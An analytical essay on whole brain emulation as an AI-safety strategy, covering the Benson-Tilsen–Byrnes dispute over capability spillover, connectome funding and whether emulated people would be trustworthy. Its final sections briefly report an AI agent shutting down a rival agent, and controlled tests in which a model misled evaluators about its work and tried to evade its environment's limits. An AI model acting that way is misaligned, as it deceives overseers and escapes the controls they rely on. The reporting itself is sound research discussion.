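Many supporters of emulation want it to help us understand the brain. The Asimov Press essay on emulation argues that by building brains on computers "we will come to understand neuroscience", and calls for an effort to industrialise the field's methods. Those are good reasons for a medical charity to fund the work, but they also make it hard to promise that AI developers will learn nothing from it.

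A narrower kind of emulation would leave out learning, as Dalrymple's plan did, and copy only the brain's fast electrical signalling. Building it would teach researchers little about how brains learn. Benson-Tilsen replies that such a copy would be accurate for perhaps 30 seconds and wrong after ten minutes, because it could not form new concepts or lasting memories. He guesses that a "one-minute human" would be about as useful as the language models that already exist.

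One commenter expected near-term projects to produce this kind of snapshot, and suggested combining many of them, with each thinking briefly about part of a problem. Benson-Tilsen asked whether any such arrangement of emulated humans who each think for 30 seconds could save the world within five years. He said the answer might decide whether he opposed emulation projects that rely mainly on wiring maps. He also said his essay could be wrong if a copy that can't learn turned out to be cheap and useful.

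### Small brains and AI companies

The longest objection in the comments came from a reader who would emulate flies first, then mice, then small primates. Researchers could test each copy against the living animal, so they would know whether they were making progress. The reader thought that alignment researchers cannot know this about their own work, and that attempts to raise human intelligence would take years to show results. The reader also claimed that an emulated mouse would almost certainly never become a runaway superintelligence, however long it ran.

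Benson-Tilsen worries that someone else would take a mouse emulation, enlarge its cortex many times over and train the result as an AI. Cost would probably not prevent this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. If the requirement falls in proportion to brain volume, a mouse would need between 4 and 17. That conversion is crude, but it suggests that a university laboratory could afford the experiment. It is much less certain that the experiment would work. Engineers already have networks designed to be easy to train, and a faithful model of mouse tissue might learn badly outside a mouse.

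Engineers can inspect every number inside today's AI models, and this has not given them a theory of intelligence. That is a good reason to doubt that a brain scan would reveal the brain's algorithms. But engineers also improved those models for years without such a theory, by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked, and they could do the same with pieces of an emulated brain.

The reader also argued that AI companies are improving their systems without drawing on brain research, so leaks from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen thinks this contradicts the reason for wanting emulation. People who hope an emulated person could rescue the world assume that person could do something the companies' AI cannot, such as quickly becoming more intelligent by modifying their own mind. If so, researchers will have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers can copy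 it, before the emulation is finished.

This reply works against plans in which emulated people outthink AI, such as Salamon's hope that fast researchers would solve alignment before anyone else built AGI. It is weaker against a plan that values emulated people only because others can trust them. Under that plan, they could have only abilities that AI already had, so the partial results would offer the companies little. But people who were no more capable than AI, and far more expensive, could do little to restrain companies that kept improving it, so the plan would need someone else to stop those companies.

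### Emulation under a ban on AGI research

The reader argued that without a ban, companies will create superintelligence whatever emulation researchers do, and that emulation becomes the safest thing to fund if there is a ban.

Benson-Tilsen replied that "WBE research is AGI research". Governments can detect large training runs more easily than theoretical work and experiments on small computers, so new algorithms would keep appearing during a ban, and each would make the ban harder to maintain. He hopes that treaties, professional norms and stigma could slow that kind of work for a long time. But an officially approved emulation programme would produce the same kind of knowledge.

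Byrnes doubts that such norms could do much. He notes that basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap is legal everywhere, and that nobody is responsible for checking it. He also expects scientists working on new kinds of AI to sincerely believe their methods are safer than language models, and to convince regulators of it. If he is right, emulation research would add only a little to the dangerous ideas that would appear anyway. If Benson-Tilsen is right that a ban could cover ideas as well as training runs, an exemption for emulation would be one of the biggest gaps in it. A ban would also give emulation researchers more time to finish, which raises both the chance of success and the harm from leaks in the inequality above. The exchange does not settle which would rise more.

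### What neuroscience has given AI so far

Past advances in AI offer some evidence of how much emulation research might speed up other AI. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts 20 advances in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, by how much neuroscience influenced them. It counts the influence as strong if neuroscience was a direct cause, and weak if there is a connection but engineers or mathematicians would plausibly have made the advance without it.

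| Debt to neuroscience | Advances |
|---|---|
| Strong | The idea of a neural network (1958), convolutional networks for images (1989) |
| Weak | Temporal-difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), rectified linear units (2011), attention (2014) |
| None | Training methods: backpropagation (1986), dropout (2012), the Adam optimiser (2014), batch normalisation (2015), learning from human feedback (2022). Network designs: long short-term memory (1997), residual connections (2015), mixture of experts (2017), transformers (2017). Others: word embeddings (2013), generative adversarial networks (2014), diffusion models (2020), scaling laws (2020) |

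The last row includes backpropagation, the standard way to train a network, and the transformer, the design behind language models. Even in the other rows, neuroscience's influence is sometimes doubtful. Convolutional networks use the same connection strengths at every point in an image, which is implausible for a real brain. Temporal-difference learning teaches a program to predict rewards by comparing each prediction with the next. Richard Sutton developed it from psychology and the mathematics of planning, almost a decade before Wolfram Schultz published the matching discovery about dopamine neurons. The appendix also cites Samuel Gershman, who argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

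Based on this record, the author credits neuroscience with a generous 20% of AI progress over the whole period, about 5% over the past 15 years and a negligible share over the past five. Counting each weak debt as half a strong one gives similar figures of 22% overall and 8% since 2011. No strong debt is more recent than 1989.

Such a count weights every advance equally, although most of the later ones refine neural networks. One borrowed idea from the 1950s may have mattered more than the next ten advances combined, so useful transfers could be rare but have very large effects.

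Benson-Tilsen also has the impression that little has passed from neuroscience to AI, but he does not think this affects his argument, because in his view neuroscience has not got far enough to offer AI developers much. The historical record cannot refute a prediction about much better neuroscience, though it counts slightly against him that neuroscientists have learned an enormous amount since 1989 while their share of AI's advances has fallen. But AI gained so many people and so much money in those decades that any outside field's share would probably have fallen.

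### An estimate of one day

The same appendix turns this history into a forecast of how much sooner AGI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation:

Speed-up = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × 1 year

The author's central values are 3% and 7%, which give 0.0021 of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low and high cases are 0.2 and 4 days. The time left until AGI does not affect the estimate, because a longer wait means more neuroscience spending, which makes the $100 million a smaller share, but also more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to.

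The 3% figure is based partly on the historical list and partly on spending. Neuroscience that might be relevant to computing receives roughly 2% of what the world spends on AI research and development. If it contributed far more than that to AI, the author argues, companies would be overlooking an obviously good investment. The author also considers a sudden breakthrough: a 20% chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would save an average of one year per decade, giving a share of 10%.

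Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote most of the appendices, and the author describes them as less polished than the main text. The main text puts yearly spending on basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion, while the appendix uses $2–4 billion in one passage and $1–2 billion in another. The discrepancy matters little, because the estimated speed-up only ranges from about a quarter of a day to about two days across these figures. A table heading also describes the result as a speed-up "per year of AI timeline", although the text says that the length of the timeline doesn't affect it. If the heading were right, a ten-year timeline would turn a speed-up of one day into eight days.

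A more serious weakness is the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI no more than the average dollar of relevant neuroscience. Benson-Tilsen claims that emulation research aims directly at the knowledge AI developers could use. If it were ten times as useful to them, the estimated speed-up would be about eight days. The average can also mislead. With the breakthrough figures above, and $15 billion of relevant neuroscience over a decade, the $100 million would have about one chance in 750 of causing a five-year jump. That averages to 2.4 days, but in this model the actual speed-up would be either five years or nothing.

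The estimate also describes a programme much too small to produce an emulation, which *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. Benson-Tilsen is talking about projects that get close to producing one. For a $20 billion programme, with $1.5 billion a year of other spending, the formula gives a speed-up of about five months, or four years if the money is ten times as useful to AI. The formula was never meant for sums that large, so these figures only roughly indicate the scale. The two positions are still compatible, since a small programme might achieve too little to do much harm.

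Even a one-day speed-up may do more harm than the spending does good. The author estimates that the same $100 million would reduce existential risk by 0.0003 percentage points, mainly by making emulation available a little sooner during a possible moratorium on AI. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation for the 2011 workshop, that each year by which superintelligence arrives sooner adds one percentage point of risk. Then a speed-up of 0.8 days adds about 0.002 points, about seven times the benefit. The spending would reduce risk overall only if each year added less than about 0.14 points. All these quantities are tiny and uncertain.

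### Flourish

One company, Flourish, is now deliberately attempting the transfer. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a June 2026 funding round, first reported by WIRED, that valued the company at $2.5 billion. Bezos provided about a fifth of the money. The neuroscientist Thomas Reardon founded Flourish in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive.

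Flourish wants to build AI that uses far less power than language models and keeps learning after its initial training. It plans a neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, partly to study cortical columns, small structures that many neuroscientists think are basic units of the brain's information processing. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of the company's neuroscientists, who wants data at several scales to support "the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. According to bb.lv's *Владелец 219-миллиардного состояния Безос создает искусственный мозг* (2026), a Russian-language account of the WIRED article, Reardon wants to build a synthetic brain that runs on 50 watts or less, and the company acknowledges that it has no results yet. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

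By the one-day formula, $500 million would speed up AI by about four days. Flourish's investors presumably hope for more, although they could make money from cheaper AI even if it arrived no sooner. Their investment weakens the argument that companies would already be paying for neuroscience if it were useful, but only slightly, because $500 million is at most half a percent of a year's spending on AI research and development.

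A low-power product would not by itself show that findings about the brain transfer to AI, because ordinary engineering might produce one. Flourish plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices well before its hoped-for breakthrough, and that model may use little of what the company learned from its microscope work. The most informative result would be a learning method that the company found in brain tissue, that AI engineers had not already tried, and that worked better than their own methods.

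Success at Flourish would be much more informative than failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the brain holds an algorithm that outsiders can extract with today's tools. Suppose also that Flourish has a 20% chance of succeeding within five years if it does, and a 2% chance of appearing to succeed for other reasons if it doesn't. Success would then raise the probability that the algorithm can be extracted from 50% to 91%, while failure would lower it only to 45%. These figures are invented, but the result will be similarly lopsided whenever the task is hard. Benson-Tilsen considers brain research very difficult and expects most of it to go five years without a breakthrough.

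Even a clear success by Flourish would not show how much emulation projects would speed up other AI. Flourish employs people to turn findings about the brain into AI, whereas an emulation project would release scans and models for other purposes. Benson-Tilsen expects companies like Flourish to quickly adopt any cheaper or more accurate tool that emulation researchers invent. On that view, emulation research is most dangerous when such a company is close to its goal and lacks something that the research would supply.

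He accepts that a breakthrough elsewhere could reverse his advice. If Flourish or another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a world-destroying AI, an emulation project would reveal little that was new. Racing to copy a person might then be worth trying.

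## The case for advancing brain mapping alone

Benson-Tilsen's argument concerns projects that aim to copy a whole person, and he is much less sure about projects that only map brains. Byrnes had already argued in 2023 that mapping should be treated as an exception because it would help alignment more than AI capabilities. Byrnes has read hundreds of papers that trace connections by older, small-scale methods, but he knows the mapping techniques less well than the results. He also thinks that people choosing which technologies to speed up can hope at best to do better than chance.

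### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The first, a learning system, consists of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet), thalamus, striatum and cerebellum. He thinks the cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. The second, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain. It contains the core logic of human social instincts and of innate drives such as hunger. He describes it as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness.

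Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a score, has a similar division. Engineers write a reward function, the rule that sets the score, and separately build a learner that improves its score. In Byrnes's view, the steering system supplies the reward function and the cortex does much of the learning. Engineers could build a powerful learner without knowing how to write a reward function that makes it care about people.

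Byrnes therefore hopes that scientists will work out the steering system first and the cortex much later. If they do it the other way round, people will be experimenting with algorithms capable of AGI, and those who want to make their systems compassionate won't know how. He thinks neuroscience is going in the wrong order. Nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning system. They care how a reward signal changes what the brain has learned, but seldom ask how the brain computes that signal. He also thinks the cortex is easier to understand because it is so uniform.

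A wiring map would be far more useful for understanding the steering system than for understanding the cortex. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, so using it to work out how the cortex learns would be like guessing an AI model's training method from its trained weights. Scientists have also written a vast number of papers on the cortex, and the MICrONS project has mapped a cubic millimetre of it in a mouse. If the cortex is uniform, a small sample provides most of the information that wiring can.

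Small samples help much less in the steering system, where every circuit is different. Byrnes estimates that a few specialist laboratories carefully describe about ten of its neuron groups a year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Researchers have studied the hunger circuits closely because obesity is a medical problem, but have neglected most of the others. A map would help scientists choose which groups to study, though they would still need theories and experiments to identify the circuits for compassion.

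This argument depends on Byrnes's two-part theory, and other people have expected more from cortical maps. The neuroscientist Clay Reid told GeekWire that the US government funded MICrONS partly in the hope that a detailed cortical circuit would inspire new designs for machine learning. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) called whole-brain mapping a critical need for "making more human-like AI". Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI and connectomics together to produce sophisticated simulations of neural circuits. Byrnes can accept that cortical wiring offers some ideas, but he claims that the existing data already provide most of them, so a bigger map would add little.

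### Why he wants the cortex understood later

Byrnes's main reason for delay is that it leaves more time for alignment research. He also considered that other kinds of AGI might arrive in the meantime, and that computer security, international rivalry and the danger of engineered pandemics might get better or worse. None of these changed his view much either way.

He expected language models and their successors to stop improving before they could radically transform the world. That has become harder to believe as the models have kept improving. If they lead to AGI first, slowing research on the cortex would not delay it, and knowledge of the steering system would help only if it applies to machines that learn quite differently from brains. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay doubted that connectomics would have much effect on either alignment or capabilities, because AI that borrows nothing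 from the brain is moving so fast, but thought it slightly more likely to help alignment.

### A map made before anyone understands learning

Byrnes would like to have emulation available too, because people would roughly know what they were getting. Another participant in the discussion of his argument suggested that an AI could study an emulated person to infer human values, even if the emulation ran too slowly to do any work.

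Like the 2011 workshop, Byrnes had long expected emulation research to lead to a brain-like AGI first. A complete map of a human brain, made before anyone understood the learning algorithm, could shorten the time between that AGI and the first emulation. Once scientists understood the algorithm, they could in principle combine it with the stored map to emulate that person. Byrnes thought emulation would still come second, but perhaps only slightly later. With very good secrecy and some luck, the people holding the map might then have a few years in which emulations existed but no other brain-like AGI did.

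He gives several reasons why the gap could still last years. A wiring map leaves out cells other than neurons, chemical signals that travel outside synapses, and anything the brain stores in gene activity. Engineers could build an AGI with artificial substitutes for the parts they didn't understand, but a copy of a person has to reproduce those parts. The most efficient way to run the brain's algorithms on chips might differ from how neurons run them, and translating a person's memories into the new format might lose some of them. An adult brain has also spent decades learning to control a particular body.

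The plan needs an unusual combination of openness and secrecy. Other scientists would have to avoid studying the cortex while the mapping went on, and the first group to work out the algorithm would have to keep it secret. An early map improves emulation's chances, but they are very low without it.

### The dispute with Benson-Tilsen

In 2026 Byrnes commented that connectomics is a beneficial part of emulation research, and that Benson-Tilsen should judge each kind of work by what people could learn from it. Benson-Tilsen conceded that his essay did not mainly address projects that only make maps, since they could not produce an emulation. He had defined his target by its goal because every route to a copied person passes through partial emulations. This meant he did not have to predict which methods were dangerous.

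He still thought publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier, including the enlarged mouse cortex he had warned about. He also wondered whether human cortex differs enough from mouse cortex to give AI developers new ideas. Byrnes answered that a map is a snapshot, which could show what an animal knows but little about how it works out something new. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so only the ability to work out new things would be a dangerous addition.

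Benson-Tilsen also objected that, in the history of AI safety, small speedups accepted for the sake of alignment have turned out badly. He thinks grantmakers failed to foresee this and funded significantly harmful work. He compared the situation to a used-car lot that probably has a good deal somewhere, where a buyer who can't tell which car it is should shop elsewhere.

Byrnes called this an overreaction, like ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier prophecies were false. He agreed that researchers had given poor excuses for publishing. They would say alignment needed an idea, overlooking that anyone building AGI would need it too and would therefore discover it anyway. He argued that reward functions are different because people can build AGI without understanding how to choose good ones, so nobody will solve that problem on the way to AGI unless they work on it deliberately.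 He pointed out that Benson-Tilsen had himself co-written a paper on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty, that would break a rule against any speedup at all. Benson-Tilsen agreed, and said the paper probably should not have been published.

Benson-Tilsen also suspected that research on reward functions is safe partly because it avoids the hard question of what values are. A very intelligent mind might examine and change its own values, and he thinks nobody can understand what values are without understanding when they survive that process. Byrnes replied that people leave the world to each new generation without a theory of this. Benson-Tilsen answered that children share human values because they are human, while an AI's designers must create its values from scratch. His answer is a good reason to expect that copying a few reward circuits won't be enough, though those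 circuits could still be a better starting point than anything engineers invent.

### Delaying AGI or preparing for it

Byrnes suggested that he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed mainly about whether to prioritize delaying AGI as long as possible or trying to solve alignment before it comes. Both want both things but weigh them differently. Benson-Tilsen wasn't certain this was the main source of disagreement, because he might oppose a large mapping project even if he thought it would noticeably help alignment.

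He offered some rough numbers, warning that they might caricature the choice. In his view AGI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years is not worth an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years. Suppose, as in the earlier calculations, that each lost year lowers the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Two lost years then cost two points, twenty times the gain. The project breaks even if it brings AGI forward by

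0.1 points ÷ 1 point per year = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

A 5% chance of losing two years also averages out to a loss of five weeks. Byrnes expects the danger to be small and thinks the map is "pretty likely to teach us important things about the alignment problem". By the one-day formula, spending $150 million on mapping would bring AGI forward by little more than a day. But that formula treats all relevant neuroscience as equally useful to AI, which is what the two men dispute.

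Byrnes argues for starting now because mapping takes decades. He imagines a bare-bones human connectome around 2040, or 2050 if money is short, followed by years of analysis. Benson-Tilsen hopes that people with enhanced intelligence will eventually solve alignment. Byrnes thinks they would want the data too, and that some research can't be hurried however clever the researchers are. But he also thinks superintelligence is somewhat more likely than not to arrive within 20 years. In that case, a human map finished in 2040 would leave only a few years to use it, and one finished in 2050 would be too late. Maps of smaller brains could arrive sooner.

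### A proposal to map five brains

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne ask Congress to give the National Science Foundation $30 million a year for five years. Of the $150 million total, about $50 million would buy equipment and $100 million would cover running costs. They estimate that a map that once would have cost a billion dollars could soon cost about $30 million. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up temporary organisations to solve particular engineering problems. Payne heads one of them, E11 Bio, which develops cheaper mapping methods. Byrnes had some part in bringing about the proposal.

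The project would map a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat, and publish everything. Prairie voles form monogamous pairs, tree shrews are highly territorial and closer to primates, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies.

| Year | Planned result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot dataset of ten cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, with cell types and major neurotransmitters labelled |
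| 3 | Labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Three more species, and a public event where alignment researchers hunt for steering circuits |
| 5 | Final datasets, and a facility open to outside users |

Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Marblestone and Payne worry that this shapes outward behaviour without changing inner drives, as a sociopath can learn to seem cooperative without caring about anyone. Mammals have several reward signals, some of which compete. Together, these signals encourage bonding, parenting and play, and limit the influence of any single impulse. By comparing species, researchers could see which arrangements of these signals all the animals share and which accompany a particular kind of social life. AI developers could then refer to those arrangements when designing rewards.

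Marblestone and Payne give no worked example of turning a circuit into a reward function, and that step looks hard. A circuit that makes a vole seek company probably responds to smells and touch, so engineers would need to choose what a software version should respond to. Attachment to one partner is also very different from concern for people in general. Byrnes seriously doubts that even chimpanzees' social drives are close enough to humans', so small mammals are a limited guide. Maps of five animal brains would not let anyone emulate a person either, although the equipment and methods would help map a human brain later.

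The plan also presents some of the spillover that Benson-Tilsen fears as a benefit. It promises a wiring template for energy-efficient neuromorphic (brain-like) chips, and it ends with a workshop where government agencies, including two that fund defence and intelligence research, would discuss neuromorphic products.

### Money for mapping since the proposal

Byrnes wrote in 2026 that a White House document on funding priorities had cited the essay. A White House report published on 21 July 2026 recommended "moonshot infrastructure" for mapping connections in mammalian brains, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for ‘moonshot infrastructure’ for connectomics*. The report mentions depression, addiction and autism as reasons. Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist at the University of Utah, feared that such large programmes would squeeze out curiosity-driven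 research, which had already suffered cuts. The recommendation came with no funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave research agencies 90 days, until October, to submit plans for carrying out the report's priorities.

In September the National Science Foundation awarded $19 million over five years to a different project, about an eighth of what Marblestone and Payne had requested. The grant will fund a national imaging observatory at the University of Vermont, led by the neuroscientist Davi Bock in partnership with the University of California San Diego (NEPM, *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub*, 2026). Its subjects include mouse neurons, shark eyes and microscopic parasites. Bock's laboratory took 21 million images for the fruit fly connectome, and according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*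 (2026) he wants to apply the technique across biology.

Other funders are paying for mapping tools. The National Institutes of Health has reissued a call for scalable technology under *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, part of a programme it expects to last ten years. In April, Convergent Research (2026) and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Meridial, an organisation that will map connectivity in living brains. E11 Bio is trying to extend its method to the whole mouse brain and has advertised for a microscopy specialist (*Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy*, 2026).

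Better tools from any of these projects would make it cheaper to map both the steering system and the cortex. Byrnes's argument supports mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem in particular, but funders focused on medicine or general biology have little reason to map those regions first.

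## Whether an emulated person would be safer than an AI system

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree about brain research, but both would welcome a finished emulation. The usual reason for trusting one is that it has human values by construction, because it copies a brain that already has them. That is only part of what trust requires. The copy must be accurate, and the person must behave well with speed and power that no human has had. Improvements to the emulation must leave those values alone, and so must competition among groups of copies. If each of these four conditions has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is

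0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

The 90% is invented, and the evidence for each condition is thin.

### Fidelity and personality

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that the slow changes in neurons are harder to model than their fast signals and more likely to affect personality. Patients who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak, so a copy with slightly inaccurate signalling might stay coherent. But small chemical changes to the slow processes alter people noticeably. Common antidepressants change how people process emotion, some sedatives impair memory, and lack of sleep disrupts the storage of what someone has learned. The author expects a slightly wrong copy to resemble the person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with a different personality and different ways of learning and handling emotion. The author says the copy might be "effectively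 drunk or insane", and that it might also drift into states that no living brain can enter.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) gives reasons to think small errors in an emulation could add up. Geneticists have linked hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence, each with a tiny effect. One of the better understood, a common variant of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the front of the brain, is associated with better working memory. Engineers building an emulation would make many choices with effects of similar size. Tracing software that misses synapses could erase or distort memories. A simulation with time steps that are too long makes neurons fire together when they should not, and halving the step typically doubles the computation.

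How much the errors matter depends on whether they push in the same direction. Suppose an emulation has 100 small faults, and each shifts some trait, such as caution, by a twentieth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). If the faults push in random directions, the total shift is typically

√100 × 0.05 = 0.5 standard deviations

which is well within the range of ordinary people. If they all push the same way, it is 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is far outside it. Random mistakes in scanning would mostly cancel, but a wrong rule for a common type of neuron would repeat the same mistake all over the brain.

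Linssen and Koene propose checking a copy at two levels. Some tests measure how often the simulated neurons fire, how regular the gaps between signals are, and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others are standard psychological tests, which let engineers compare the emulation's scores with the original person's.

| Test | What the person does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| N-back | Responds when a letter matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier | Working memory |
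| Stroop | Names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour | Control of attention |
| Wisconsin Card Sorting | Changes strategy as the feedback changes | Flexibility |
| Tower of London | Solves a planning puzzle | Planning |
| Personal memory | Recalls events from the person's own life | Whether individual memories survived |

The emulation's profile should match the original person's, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. Engineers could run the same model with shorter time steps or more precise numbers and see whether the scores change.

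Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient". They expect uploading itself to change a person's personality, needs and goals, because leaving the body behind is so radical. They suggest testing immediately after the upload, before the person has time to adapt.

That timing works for checking the hardware and software, but it is a serious limitation for judging safety. Faults in the slow processes would appear later, when testers could no longer easily tell them from a person's natural reaction to becoming software. Most of the tests also measure ability, so a copy could match the original on all of those and still care less about other people. Some of the proposed tests cover social understanding and helping others, but they cannot show how someone would act with real power.

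Scientists also don't agree on how accurate an emulation should be. Jeffrey Brown, a doctoral student who builds AI tools for brain mapping, makes this point in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, a collection of views from MIT researchers. He adds that if researchers are careless, people could give up their health or their agency to a digital model that isn't really them.

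### What a faithful copy might do with power

Even a perfect emulation of a person might not be safe. As Bostrom points out, people can be cruel and selfish, and the evidence about how any particular person behaves comes from ordinary life, where others of similar ability can object, leave or call the police. A faithful emulation would do what that person would do in conditions the person never faced. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would wait almost 17 subjective hours for a colleague to speak for one minute, so its main company would be other emulations, perhaps its own copies.

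Copying also concentrates the risk of choosing the wrong person. Suppose that 1% of screened candidates would abuse great power. If a project makes a thousand copies of one candidate, there is a 1% chance that all of them are dangerous. If it emulates a thousand different candidates, about ten are probably dangerous, but the other 990 can oppose them. The mixed group is safer as long as the majority notices the danger in time, but it needs a thousand scans and loses the easy cooperation that Salamon expected between copies of one person.

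Someone could also force a trustworthy emulation to act badly. Linssen and Koene imagine a computer virus that tortures an emulated person until somebody pays a ransom. The same attacker could demand a password or a favourable safety report. Linssen and Koene doubt that full security is possible, and expect attackers and defenders to adapt to each other indefinitely. They also think outsiders could read an emulation's memories and thoughts more easily than a living person's, which would help both honest supervisors and blackmailers.

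### Improving an emulation

An emulation that only matched a human might not be useful for long, so its owners would want to improve it, probably by the trial and error that Salamon described. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines owners testing changes on thousands or millions of copies, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Shulman expects most copies with altered brain software to be impaired or mentally ill.

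Selection of this kind can change values even if nobody intends it. Suppose that in each round engineers keep the most productive of 1,000 altered copies, and that among these copies productivity has a weak negative correlation of −0.2 with concern for other people. The best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in productivity, so its concern for others falls on average by

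0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 0.64 standard deviations per round

or 6.4 after ten rounds, measured against the variation among altered copies. With no correlation at all, concern for others would still wander by about √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations over ten rounds, in a direction nobody chose. Engineers could select for concern as well, but they would probably measure it less reliably than productivity.

They could also work slowly, so that each improved generation has time to look for safer methods. Or they could stop after a small improvement and ask the slightly cleverer emulations to work on safe AI. Either plan fails if a rival keeps going. Shulman thinks competition could force everyone to adopt any alterations that raise output but increase the risk of insanity or changed values.

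A human mind with partly damaged values might still preserve some of what people care about, whereas an AI with unrelated goals might preserve nothing. But humans are capable of malice, so a damaged human mind may be somewhat more likely than an indifferent machine to cause outcomes worse than extinction.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* expresses doubt that an emulated person is a better starting point than an AI system for building an aligned superintelligence. Making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger change than giving them a drug, and its effects would probably be harder to interpret than the effects of changing a system whose design engineers control.

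### Clans of copies

Shulman's main argument is about superorganisms, which he defines as groups of related emulations that are each willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He argues that an unregulated market would favour such groups.

One advantage of clans is that their members will accept deletion, while an emulation that fears it will resist. Restarting an emulation from its most productive state, as Salamon suggested, means deleting the tired copy. Shulman thinks frequent restarts could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so.

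If people can copy workers freely, they will keep copying them until an hour's wage barely pays for an hour of computing. If both are $10, a clan whose members produce $30 of work an hour can pay up to $30 for that hour of computing and so outbid everyone else. Emulations that insist on their own survival can then no longer pay for the hardware they run on.

Only a few people would need unusual beliefs for this to start. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death. Since emulations are easy to copy, one suitable person could found an enormous clan.

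Clans would also avoid some of the drift that selection causes. Each member could work briefly, and a fresh copy from the same saved state could replace it before experience changed its values. But the founder's values would persist, whether good or bad.

In Shulman's most alarming example, two powers can each destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would hold back because each would face a 90% chance of dying. The threat would hardly deter a clan, which could replace its lost members once it had built new computers. Shulman also thinks an economy of emulations could double in size within weeks, so a small lead could quickly become military dominance, and countries that banned clans might not be able to stay out of the contest.

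The same loyalty could solve problems that governments can't solve now. Two hostile states could send joint inspection teams anywhere in each other's territory, with one clan's members watching the other's. The inspectors would send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, forgetting what they had seen. They could report a broken treaty without taking military secrets home. A government could also assign a trusted copy to watch each resident. It might use that power to stop people building terrible weapons or to protect a democratic constitution, or it might create a permanent tyranny.

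Shulman concludes that clans make it easier for a single authority to control the world. That raises the danger of rule by a group with bad values but lowers the danger that endless competition will eliminate happiness, humour and other things people value. He recommends choosing, testing and educating the first emulations carefully, because their characters would shape what followed.

This argument is theoretical and depends on emulations being the cheapest skilled workers available. If AI systems are cheaper, the market will select among them instead. AI systems already work rather like Shulman's clans, since a company runs many instances of one model and ends each when its task is done. Systems with a shared origin have not always cooperated. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* describes an experiment in which several agents running on Claude competed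 for resources and good scores in a shared workspace. One of them, running on Claude Mythos 5, shut down a rival. Emulated copies of one person might feel more loyalty to each other, but nobody has been able to test that.

### AI alignment in late 2026

The alternative to emulation is to align AI systems directly. In October 2026, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident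 that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. It lists several ways this could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Even so, Anthropic raised its overall rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. ITmedia links the change to controlled tests in which Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of its environment.

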